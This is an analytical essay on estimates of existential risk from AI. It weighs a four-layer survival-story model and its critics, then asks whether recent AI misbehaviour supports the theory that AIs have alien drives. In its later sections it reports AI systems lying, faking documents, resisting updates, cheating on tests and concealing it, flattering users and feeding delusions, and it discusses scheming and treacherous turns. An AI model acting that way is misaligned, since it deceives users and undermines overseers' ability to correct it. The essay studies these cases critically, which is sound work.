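In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. The main objection is that AI systems of roughly human ability could help design better ones, and each improvement could speed up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics reply that language models will not learn to plan just by getting bigger, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think these points may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

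In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. But governments do not agree that AI threatens everyone's existence, its builders can expect large rewards, and any country or company that stops has to worry that its rivals will continue. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could change this, as the Hindenburg disaster did for airships. The accident would have to be large, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fixable detail. The ban would also have to last for thousands of years, and none of the precedents they cite has lasted that long.

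In the *alignment* story, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals. This asks less of them than pursuing the goals their developers intend. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would do. Cappelen and colleagues see four obstacles:

- Companies will want AI workers that promote the company's success, often at other people's expense.
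- AI systems will compete with people for resources and control, because power is useful for almost any goal.
- If an AI turned out to be indifferent to people, developers would go back to work on one they could exploit.
- Existing alignment methods do not inspire confidence.

In the *oversight* story, extremely powerful AI systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over a long time. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000 every year, humanity would have only about a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. AI could help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new dangers to sometimes outpace the safeguards. They also expect developers to respond to any success by building something more powerful.

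### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cappelen and colleagues picture the stories as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and destruction happens only if it gets through all four. The probability of that is

P(all four fail) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

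Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. For example, if a ban fails because countries are racing one another, companies in that race may also rush their safety work. We should therefore estimate the chance of alignment under those rushed conditions rather than average ones.

Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

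| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% |

Multiplying the stories' chances of failure quickly magnifies disagreements. The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, but thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely. (The paper mistakenly applies this factor to their estimates of survival, which differ by a factor of about three.) Even one person's uncertainty can produce a wide range. Someone who gives each story between a 5 and a 25 percent chance should put the risk between 32 and 81 percent. The paper mistakenly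 gives the lower figure as 24 percent.

This may be one reason people who have thought hard about the risk still disagree so much. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), AI models' estimates cluster around 10 percent, but human experts' estimates do not converge.

Cappelen and colleagues use the multiplication to draw a firmer conclusion, that it is hard to get the risk below 5 percent. Suppose we are 80 percent confident that one of the plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI. That leaves a 20 percent chance that it will arrive, so to keep the total risk under 5 percent we must be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will then work. They argue that the challenges to each story make the strong optimist's figures inappropriate.

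This approach puts some of the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. That seems fair, because a story in which AI destroys humanity and a story in which a worldwide ban lasts for three thousand years both sound speculative.

### Ways to survive that are not on the list

The formula gives the probability that all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues use it as the probability that humanity is destroyed, but the two are equal only if there is no other way to survive. If there is another way, the formula counts survival by that route as destruction. Dembski's filter has a similar fault, since it attributes to design anything that regularity and chance do not explain.

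The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this objection with an example in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. Suppose many superhuman AI systems exist, and some or all of them have goals that conflict with ours. No plateau in AI progress prevented them, they are not aligned, and people can no longer switch them off. Humanity might still survive because the other systems would stop any one that tried to take control. Dung compares this to our present situation, in which no single person can destroy humanity and a large group that wanted to would find it hard to organise.

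Cappelen and colleagues had already called this possibility a limiting case of oversight. But they define oversight as *people* detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and most of their arguments against relying on it concern how the safeguards people use could fail. Dung points out that those arguments do not seem to apply directly to a balance of power among AIs. Cappelen and colleagues' point about fluctuation still applies, because the balance would have to hold for thousands of years. Small countries have sometimes survived because their powerful neighbours kept one another in check, but not always.

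In *Responses to Critics*, published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues say they are happy to accept a fifth story. They support it with a simple model in which every superintelligent AI has an even chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and as long as they all bargain instead of fighting, humanity should survive with about half the available resources. They then give reasons to doubt the model. The AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone anyway, or aligning a system might leave it weaker than its rivals.

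This reply covers only the part of Dung's example in which aligned AIs protect people from misaligned ones. Dung also allows that none of the AIs might be aligned. A balance among unaligned AIs could be more fragile, but it would not require any of them to be aligned.

### Why "everything else" does not complete the list

An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all story, "humanity survives in some other way". Cappelen and colleagues suggest this in their original paper and see no obvious reason why the added story would prove the strong optimist right.

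Dung replies that this makes the list complete only in a logical sense. An estimate improves when we think about a possibility and adjust our figures for it, and we can't do that for possibilities defined as the ones we haven't considered. Broadening the four categories to cover everything doesn't help either. If nobody thought about rival AIs when estimating the chance of oversight, that estimate is too low, even if the definition of oversight includes them.

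Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how arbitrary the number for "everything else" would be. The moderate optimist might give it an even chance, as she did the other stories, which would halve her risk from 6.25 to 3.125 percent. But if she learned that it contained four separate stories and gave each an even chance, the risk would fall to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that we can probably state the risk only given an assumed value for "everything else."

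We can still work out how much a given value would matter. If *u* is the chance that an unlisted route succeeds when all four stories have failed, then

P(destruction) = P(all four fail) × (1 − u)

If *u* is 20 percent, both risks fall by a fifth, the moderate optimist's from 6.25 to 5 percent and the pessimist's from 65.61 to about 52.5 percent. If *u* were above about 24 percent, the pessimist would have to say that humanity will probably survive. The moderate optimist would need a *u* of 84 percent to get her risk down to 1 percent. An incomplete list is therefore a serious problem for the claim that catastrophe is more likely than not, but much less of a problem for the weaker claim that the risk is too high to ignore.

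### Upper and lower bounds

Dung treats the formula's result as an upper bound, because a missing survival story can only make the result too high. He gets a lower bound from the more common approach of describing ways AI could destroy humanity and adding up their probabilities, without counting anything twice. Leaving out one of those ways makes the total too low. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents a project of this kind, a branching diagram of threats in which readers enter their own probability for each one.

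CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the idea with a die. One side has a star, two are blank, and you have not seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star must be at least 1/6, because you have seen one star, and at most 4/6, because you have seen two blanks. Looking at another side will raise the lower bound or reduce the upper one. Similarly, Dung hopes that examining more and more specific scenarios will bring the two estimates of AI risk closer together.

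He also suggests checking whether someone's lower bound is above her upper bound. If it is, at least one of her estimates must be wrong. But consistent bounds may still both be wrong, because they depend on the probabilities used to calculate them. We can work out the die's probabilities by counting its sides, but the pessimist's 65.61 percent is an upper bound only for someone who accepts that each story has a 10 percent chance.

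Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, gives a reason to think the formula's estimate could even be too low. Some risks build up gradually. Before a financial crisis, banks may grow more fragile and interdependent for years, until a shock they would once have survived brings many of them down. Modest AI systems throughout the economy, government and the armed forces might weaken society in a similar way. If so, a plateau in AI capabilities would not guarantee survival.

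Cappelen and colleagues answer that if modest systems destroyed humanity over a few centuries, those systems would count as powerful enough to do it, so there would have been no technical plateau. This preserves the formula but makes a plateau less likely, so anyone who estimated the probability of a plateau with only superintelligence in mind should lower that estimate. They also admit that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over AI without either building a powerful system. The formula gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction by powerful AI, and does not cover everything that could go wrong because of AI.

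### The party guest

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to your party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party, or a babysitter who cancels. There could be other reasons, so in principle you will overestimate the chance that he comes. But if he does stay away, it would be strange if the reason wasn't on your list. They think their stories, in which oversight now includes AIs that supervise other AIs, cover most of the ways humanity might plausibly survive.

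We can trust the party list because we know many people who have missed parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside superintelligence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and argues that we can't learn from any of them whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The survival stories come from careful thought about two premises. That has some value, but Darwin also thought carefully about heredity, and his list of theories was still incomplete.

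Experience does not always help people notice what is missing, either. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a system's failure into categories. When they left some causes off, both students and experienced mechanics barely noticed. If mechanics can overlook missing causes in their own trade, philosophers could overlook a way to survive machines that do not exist yet.

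The analogy also has a mathematical problem. Cappelen and colleagues need the list to cover most of the ways in which humanity *survives*, but even if it did, their estimate of the risk could still be far off. Suppose the four stories account for 95 percent of the total chance of survival. The moderate optimist gives those stories a combined chance of 93.75 percent, so the total chance of survival is 93.75 / 0.95, or about 98.7 percent. That leaves a risk of about 1.3 percent, so the formula's 6.25 percent was almost five times too high. The same assumption would lower the pessimist's risk only from 65.61 to about 63.8 percent.

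In both cases the error is less than five percentage points, so Cappelen and colleagues are right if that is what they mean by "small". But they also want to show that the risk is at least 5 percent, and an error of that size could change whether the estimate reaches that threshold.

### How likely is alignment to fail?

The estimates for the listed stories may be wrong too. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues do not significantly challenge the alignment story. They show that AI systems may come into conflict with people, but conflict does not always end in destruction. Countries have long-term goals, favour their own citizens and often clash, but we would not conclude from this alone that they will wipe out humanity.

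Svarc says the same about the pursuit of power. A father needs some power and money to look after his children, but it does not follow that he should always want more. To show that destruction is likely, Cappelen and colleagues would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in their paper.

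They reply that countries keep the peace partly because each can hurt the others, and people may have no way to hurt a superintelligence. This is a good answer to the comparison with countries, but it shows only that an AI could destroy us without risk to itself, not that it would want to. They add that they never said alignment was very unlikely, and that each of their challenges only needs to lower its probability a little.

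Svarc's last criticism is about failed alignment methods. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, could protect humanity in the long run. As evidence, they cite a DeepMind spreadsheet with almost 100 examples of AI systems doing something other than what their developers wanted. Svarc points out that half of the examples are older than the method, and that many do not involve reinforcement learning. The paper also cites a study of goal misgeneralisation, but the researchers designed many of the study's examples to produce the problem, and warned that these are little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

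He suggests that the age and variety of the examples could support a better argument: if many different methods have failed, the next one will probably fail too. This kind of argument is reasonable, but it also requires knowing how many methods succeeded, which a spreadsheet of only failures doesn't show. Cappelen and colleagues respond with newer experiments on leading models, which are better evidence that alignment remains unsolved.

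Changing the estimated chance of alignment can matter more than adding an unlisted survival story. If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to raise that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, her estimate of catastrophic risk would fall from 6.25 to 2.5 percent. Adding an unlisted story with a 20 percent chance of success would lower it only to 5 percent.

### When one layer affects another

Grossi doubts that we should start from even chances. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the best way to oversee it will probably involve other AIs that are aligned, and these won't be available if alignment has failed. Grossi therefore halves the chance of oversight to 25 percent, which raises the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25 to 9.375 percent, an increase of half, although he calls it roughly a third. He notes that a ban on research is also a crude form of oversight, and that it has also failed by this stage.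 Removing it too raises the risk to about 10.4 percent.

These figures are only illustrations, because they depend on how he divides oversight into kinds. The original 6.25 percent has the same weakness. If we combined alignment and oversight into a single story, "powerful AI does not destroy us", and gave each of the three remaining stories an even chance, the risk would be 12.5 percent. Giving each story an even chance is therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how many stories we count.

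Grossi objects more broadly that the model is linear. It treats destruction as passing through one layer after another, but accidents in complicated systems often happen because the parts affect each other in unexpected ways. Suppose an accident frightens governments into trying to ban AI research. Funding disappears, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, perhaps because earlier AIs have been improving themselves. People then know less about supervising it than they would have without the attempted ban.

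The formula can allow for this, because the chance of oversight already assumes that the ban has failed. But it is easy to overlook, and it complicates decisions. Suppose that campaigning for a ban raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, but lowers the chance of oversight after a failed ban from 0.5 to 0.3. The moderate optimist's risk then rises from 6.25 to 7 percent.

### Catastrophe by some route

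If the pessimist is right about all four stories and nobody finds a fifth, she can conclude that AI will probably destroy humanity, but not how or why. Cappelen and colleagues say they do not consider whether this would happen through military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else.

AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans in many ways. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts them into five groups by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. The fifth group covers deaths that no one intended. Only one of the five groups requires an AI that intends to kill us.

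Even the alignment story can fail in ways that contradict the alien-drives theory, which attributes failure to strange goals that nobody intended. AI workers that promote a company's success at other people's expense might have the goals their developers wanted. Both accounts predict that alignment in the paper's sense will fail, so the failure alone does not show which is right.

The pessimist might split her 65.61 percent chance of catastrophe into 25 points for AIs with strange goals, 20 for AIs that faithfully serve competing companies, and the rest for people who use AI to kill. She would then believe that catastrophe is likely and that each of these three accounts of it is probably false. If she heard that talks on a worldwide ban had collapsed, she should raise her estimate of the risk, but she would learn nothing from it about what goals training gives AI systems.

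## Whether today's AI misbehaviour supports the alien-drives theory

Evidence about AI systems' goals is more likely to come from their behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this behaviour already fits their theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow an AI instead of designing it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book, describes gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. It strengthens whatever improves the model's score, and it tends to find the easiest mechanism, even a crude impulse that only happens to produce good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI to have a tangle of such impulses. They think that once it could reshape the world, it would satisfy these impulses in ways that had nothing to do with being helpful, and human extinction would be a side effect.

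### Six kinds of misbehaviour

An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually coincide with helping would both behave well in ordinary situations. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual ones. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six kinds of misbehaviour:

1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
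2. In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
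6. Chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether this list fits better with the theory that AIs have alien drives or the theory that it is easy to make them nice. The second theory does have supporters. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that AIs are basically learning to do what people intend, and calls them "really nice and somewhat naive". The six cases are a problem for that view. Yudkowsky and Soares could conclude that their theory does better than this one without repeating the mistake of the two-model argument. But they also want to conclude that the drives are alien, which requires considering other explanations.

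Several of the cases have fairly ordinary explanations. S.K., a writer who mostly defends the theory, reproduces instructions that xAI allegedly gave Grok, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 with instructions that invited scheming. Anthropic found extreme actions rare and hard to elicit in the final version, though more common than in earlier models. A model rewarded for passing tests can start faking passes without having a strange goal. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that training often rewarded models for flattery.

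They could reply that alien drives arise in just this way, when developers reward one thing, hope for another, and get a drive nobody wanted. That is reasonable, but it makes much of the theory uncontroversial, since almost everyone agrees that careless rewards produce bad habits. The list would have to support the theory's more distinctive claims, that the resulting drives are deeply inhuman and would be lethal in a superintelligence.

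The cases of psychosis come closest to supporting the theory. When asked in the abstract, ChatGPT answers that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet it has encouraged them in long conversations, so simple ignorance doesn't explain the behaviour. But Yudkowsky and Soares mention an explanation other than alien drives, that the model may in some sense lose access to this knowledge after six hours of talking to someone in crisis, and they write that "ultimately, we can only speculate."

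The same page has better evidence of strangeness in examples outside the list. When chatbots talk to each other, their conversation can turn into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them from threats. These examples are less alarming than blackmail but harder to explain as imitations of people.

### Human drives

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) propose a third theory in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the answer, but we can still judge their argument on its merits.

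They say that people do everything on the list, and that even Hitler was a real person, so the evidence fits a "human drives" theory better than an alien one. They add that the behaviour is rare. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

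The comparison needed a third option, that language models misbehave because they have picked up human vices. We should expect this, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If their drives were alien, it would be a little surprising that so much of their misbehaviour is lying, cheating and flattery.

But a model trained to imitate people may behave like a person whatever is going on inside it. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a little tuning can give the same model a good or a bad persona. They compare these personas to masks, and say the machinery that selects between them is what matters. If so, Grok's Nazi persona is poor evidence that Grok has either human or alien drives.

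S.K. answers that some of the behaviour isn't human at all. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit, and some Claude models showed the same fascination. S.K. also doubts that an ordinary person given Grok's instructions would have started calling himself MechaHitler. The Grok example is a good point, but it may show only that a model changes roles far more easily than a person does.

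Human drives would not be very reassuring either. S.K. suggests that aligning AIs with human drives might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. One reader, replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because he would have preferences that other people do not share. That seems right, but it supports the conclusion that AI is dangerous without needing the alien-drives theory. Strange drives might also turn out to be harmless. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats this as an open question.

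### Can anything count against the theory?

Barnett and colleagues also call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They say that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could also doubt the friendliness of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. He might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but we rightly ignore the second possibility without specific evidence of a plot.

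The two halves of their case are in tension. If the six kinds of misbehaviour are evidence for human drives over alien ones, then the alien-drives theory did make predictions, and its predictions were worse than its rival's. The cookie example also relies on knowledge we don't have about AIs. We trust the colleague because we have met many people and know very few are poisoners.

Still, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot count misbehaviour in favour of their theory and treat good behaviour as irrelevant. Let T be the theory and M the observation that an AI misbehaves in some test. Then

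P(T) = P(T | M) × P(M) + P(T | not M) × P(not M)

The theory's probability before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after the two possible results, so if misbehaviour would raise it, good behaviour must lower it.

However, the two effects need not be the same size. Suppose that in a strange, high-pressure test an AI misbehaves 10 percent of the time if it has alien drives, and 2 percent of the time if AIs are easy to make nice. One failure then favours alien drives by five to one. One clean result favours niceness by only 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.09 to one, so it takes about 19 independent clean results to cancel one failure. Ordinary conversations that go well are even weaker evidence, because nearly all of them would go well under either theory. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right to pay more attention to unusual situations. But good behaviour in many different unusual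 situations would be evidence against alien drives.

We can infer little from the fact that today's models don't openly plot against humanity. S.K. points out that no known model can survive without people or take over, so a model that tried to destroy us would gain nothing. Other defenders, in the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, say that the case for AI risk has to rest on logic, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A logical argument can establish a risk before anyone observes it, but the premises of this one are claims about what training does to a neural network, and those claims need evidence.

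Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument when they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain results only after seeing them. In their view, the two neither anticipated language models nor predicted that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly. Successful predictions that rival theories did not make would support the theory more. One reader on the forum notes that unintended behaviour caused by rewards was not such a prediction. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Researchers had noticed this sort of problem before Yudkowsky first wrote about making AI friendly.

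Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that lessons from today's models may not carry over to superintelligence, because a new kind of algorithm could arrive or AIs could rewrite themselves. They are probably right, but then bad behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, just as good behaviour is.

### Arguments from how training works

The best defence of the theory is that Yudkowsky and Soares have direct arguments for it, which they made before most of these incidents happened, so it never depended on the list of incidents or on ruling out rival theories.

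Another page of the supplement gives the example of training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Each preference would produce a red barn, so training would not select between them, but they would lead to very different behaviour in an AI that was much smarter or had other options. This is the same problem as with the agent that learned to go to a place instead of getting a coin, but extended to everything an AI might want.

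The analogy with evolution is supposed to show that such mismatches are normal. Squirrels bury nuts because they have an urge to, not because they want to pass on their genes. A squirrel that planned for its genes would need a brain that could understand winter and mating, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had one. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar when sweet food was usually nutritious, and they kept the taste after inventing sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll offering people, for one dollar, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children whom they would never meet. Nearly half declined. (They advise against taking the poll too seriously.)

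Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent is more like human learning. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very likely come to think so too.

S.K. replies that societies have also taught people to condemn sex outside marriage, with less success. A reader of Barnett and colleagues answers that being able to adjust every connection does not mean knowing how to adjust it. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of success, and an automatic rule adjusts the connections. This is a strong reply, because finer control over the network does not help if the measure fails to distinguish "be helpful" from "seem helpful".

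Another difference weakens the squirrel example. Squirrels had no concept of genes when evolution gave them the urge to bury nuts. A language model has already learned a great deal about helpfulness from human writing before developers begin rewarding it for being helpful, so a crude substitute may not be the easiest thing for training to produce. The analogy shows that a process can select for one goal and produce creatures that want something else, but not how often this happens or that the result would be deadly.

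Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there will be only one chance to get alignment right, which was the point of their comparison with a spacecraft near Mars. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and people could notice and correct problems with AIs in a similar position. S.K. points to the AI 2027 scenario, in which AIs become misaligned over several generations and researchers miss an important stage because they can no longer read the models' reasoning. The scenario is fictional, but gradual progress does not guarantee that anyone will notice what is going wrong.

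Whoever is right, this argument is about what happens after a mistake. It gives no reason to expect alien drives in particular, since a superintelligence with cruel human drives would be just as hard to correct.

### Rejecting other people's plans

Criticism of alignment methods is a separate part of the case. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviews a series of proposals and argues that most would not solve what he considers the central problem, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not.

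One proposal is to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares answers that nobody knows how to keep an AI pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, through such a turn, and that truth is harder to define than diamond. Another proposal is to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He expects the first system's concepts to become unintelligible to the second unless the second takes the same turn, in which case people would have to keep the second system honest too. He thinks that dividing the work among many narrow AI services would produce either services too weak to matter or one service that poses the whole alignment problem by itself.

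These are serious objections for anyone who expects a sharp left turn. But Soares rejected the plans because he thinks they would not survive an event that his own view predicts, not because he tested them and they failed. Their rejection therefore can't be independent evidence for that view, just as a doctor can't confirm a diagnosis by pointing out that it rules out most of the available treatments. When he imagines someone doubting that the turn will happen, he says that this is "simply assuming this hard problem away", but the doubter could reply that Soares is assuming that the problem exists.

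Soares says that he is describing his thinking rather than fully arguing for it, and that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans. He praises a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth for at least attacking the right problem, but doubts that it will work. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody seems to be working on the problems he considers central. He denies that his pessimism comes from thinking alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. If these problems are neglected, the lack of a solution partly reflects a lack of effort, so it is weaker evidence about what AIs are like.

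### Counting possible minds

The barn example shows that many drives are compatible with good behaviour in training. To conclude that an AI will probably end up with a bad drive, we need to know which drives training favours. Gyges says in *Counting Arguments and AI* that Yudkowsky's case skips this step and resembles a creationist argument.

Gyges thinks Yudkowsky makes the same mistake about minds that creationists make about proteins, and calls the result "doom of the gaps". Creationists calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could not have found the useful ones. The lawyers for Arkansas relied on a similar calculation about the origin of life. But evolution modifies existing proteins rather than drawing new ones at random. The protein that detects green light would be hopelessly improbable to assemble from scratch, but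 it is about 96 percent the same as the one that detects red light, so a few changes can turn one into the other. Similarly, the space of possible minds is vast and very little of it is friendly, but developers start from human data and from earlier systems that people have studied, rather than picking at random.

This is a fair criticism of some of what Yudkowsky and Soares have written. The supplement argues, for instance, that *most possible* goals related to role-playing would lead to disaster if an AI pursued them hard enough. But Gyges treats the book's phrase "vanishingly unlikely" as a technical term that makes sense only for a random draw, when it may just mean "very unlikely". The squirrel argument is also about how training works, rather than a counting argument. Its claim, which might be wrong, is that training favours shallow impulses because they are easy to find.

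In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope test this style of reasoning on a case where we know the answer. They dispute the claim that AIs will probably become schemers, which behave well in training to gain power later. One argument for this claim is that a schemer could have almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They argue that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and nearly every rule that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong. Yet networks trained this way do learn to solve sums they have not seen.

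Other researchers showed that the bad solutions exist by deliberately training networks to do almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close to the good ones, but ordinary training did not produce them.

In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes replies that a sensible counting argument gives simpler possibilities more weight, and that this version correctly predicts that networks will generalise. He adds that an AI capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so its answers would not narrow down its goals. Goals do differ from sums in this way. But Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if we have other reasons to rule out that kind of scheming. Another commenter points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix the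 agent that ignored it, although countless odd goals would still have fitted the training.

Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which is far too confident. They find the arguments for scheming weak, but a weak argument for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, and they only briefly give positive reasons to doubt that scheming will arise.

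"Most" has no meaning until we decide how to count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

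One commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily because they are useful. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that favours not killing people as strongly as evolution favours legs. The commenter defends counting arguments, but his own estimates depend mostly on training. He gives a random superintelligent network a minuscule chance of being friendly, rising to about 20 percent after training on human data and perhaps 50 percent after further training, though these are rough figures he made up on the spot.

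### When good behaviour is no reassurance

Training might produce an AI that behaves well only because it knows people are watching. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI stops pretending. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares this idea to a defence of belief in God.

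Many philosophers regard suffering that seems to serve no purpose as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that it may serve a purpose our minds are too limited to grasp. Bostrom's critics proposed testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. He answered that a clever enough AI might behave well to get out. In both cases, believers protect their belief from unwelcome evidence by appealing to a mind far superior to ours.

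The defence can prove too much. If any suffering might serve a greater good, a believer who finds an injured child has no way of knowing whether to help. And if any AI might be hiding its abilities, Danaher says, then IBM's Watson, the computer that won a television quiz, might already have been doing so. He sees two ways to respond. We could reject this result as absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, or we could accept it and be even more worried than Bostrom, in which case we should stop AI research altogether. Danaher does not think his comparison rules out AI risk, and he notes a difference that favours Bostrom. If God made everything, then everything we see is evidence about him, while a few tests in a sealed environment reveal much less about an AI.

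The comparison with sceptical theists is less damaging than it was in 2015, because AI deception is no longer just an abstract possibility. S.K. says leading models probably recognise when people are testing them. That gives us a reason to distrust particular tests, whereas sceptical theists can appeal only to the general limits of human understanding.

But the treacherous turn also weakens the argument from the six kinds of misbehaviour. An AI that was good at hiding its aims would not have blackmailed anyone in a test or cheated so clumsily that users noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that weak AIs reveal drives that stronger ones will learn to conceal. Then a decline in visible misbehaviour could mean either that alignment methods are working or that models are getting better at hiding, and we could not tell which by counting incidents.

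## What alignment experiments show about competing accounts of misbehaviour

Experiments can distinguish between theories that fit the same incidents. Researchers can change one thing about a model, such as its training data or its beliefs about what earns a high score, and see whether its behaviour changes as a theory predicts. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results bear on at least six accounts of why trained models misbehave.

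### Six accounts

- *Alien drives:* training gives models strange goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If so, models should sometimes go to trouble over things that neither human habits nor training rewards explain. Training away one symptom should leave the drive free to show itself elsewhere.
- *Reward-seeking:* models learn to work out what their grader wants, and do that even when users or developers want something else. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, usually another program. If a reward-seeker's beliefs about the grader change, its behaviour should change too.
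- *Narrow generalisation:* safety training teaches good behaviour in some situations, and the lesson does not reach others. Misbehaviour should be most common in situations that the training left out.
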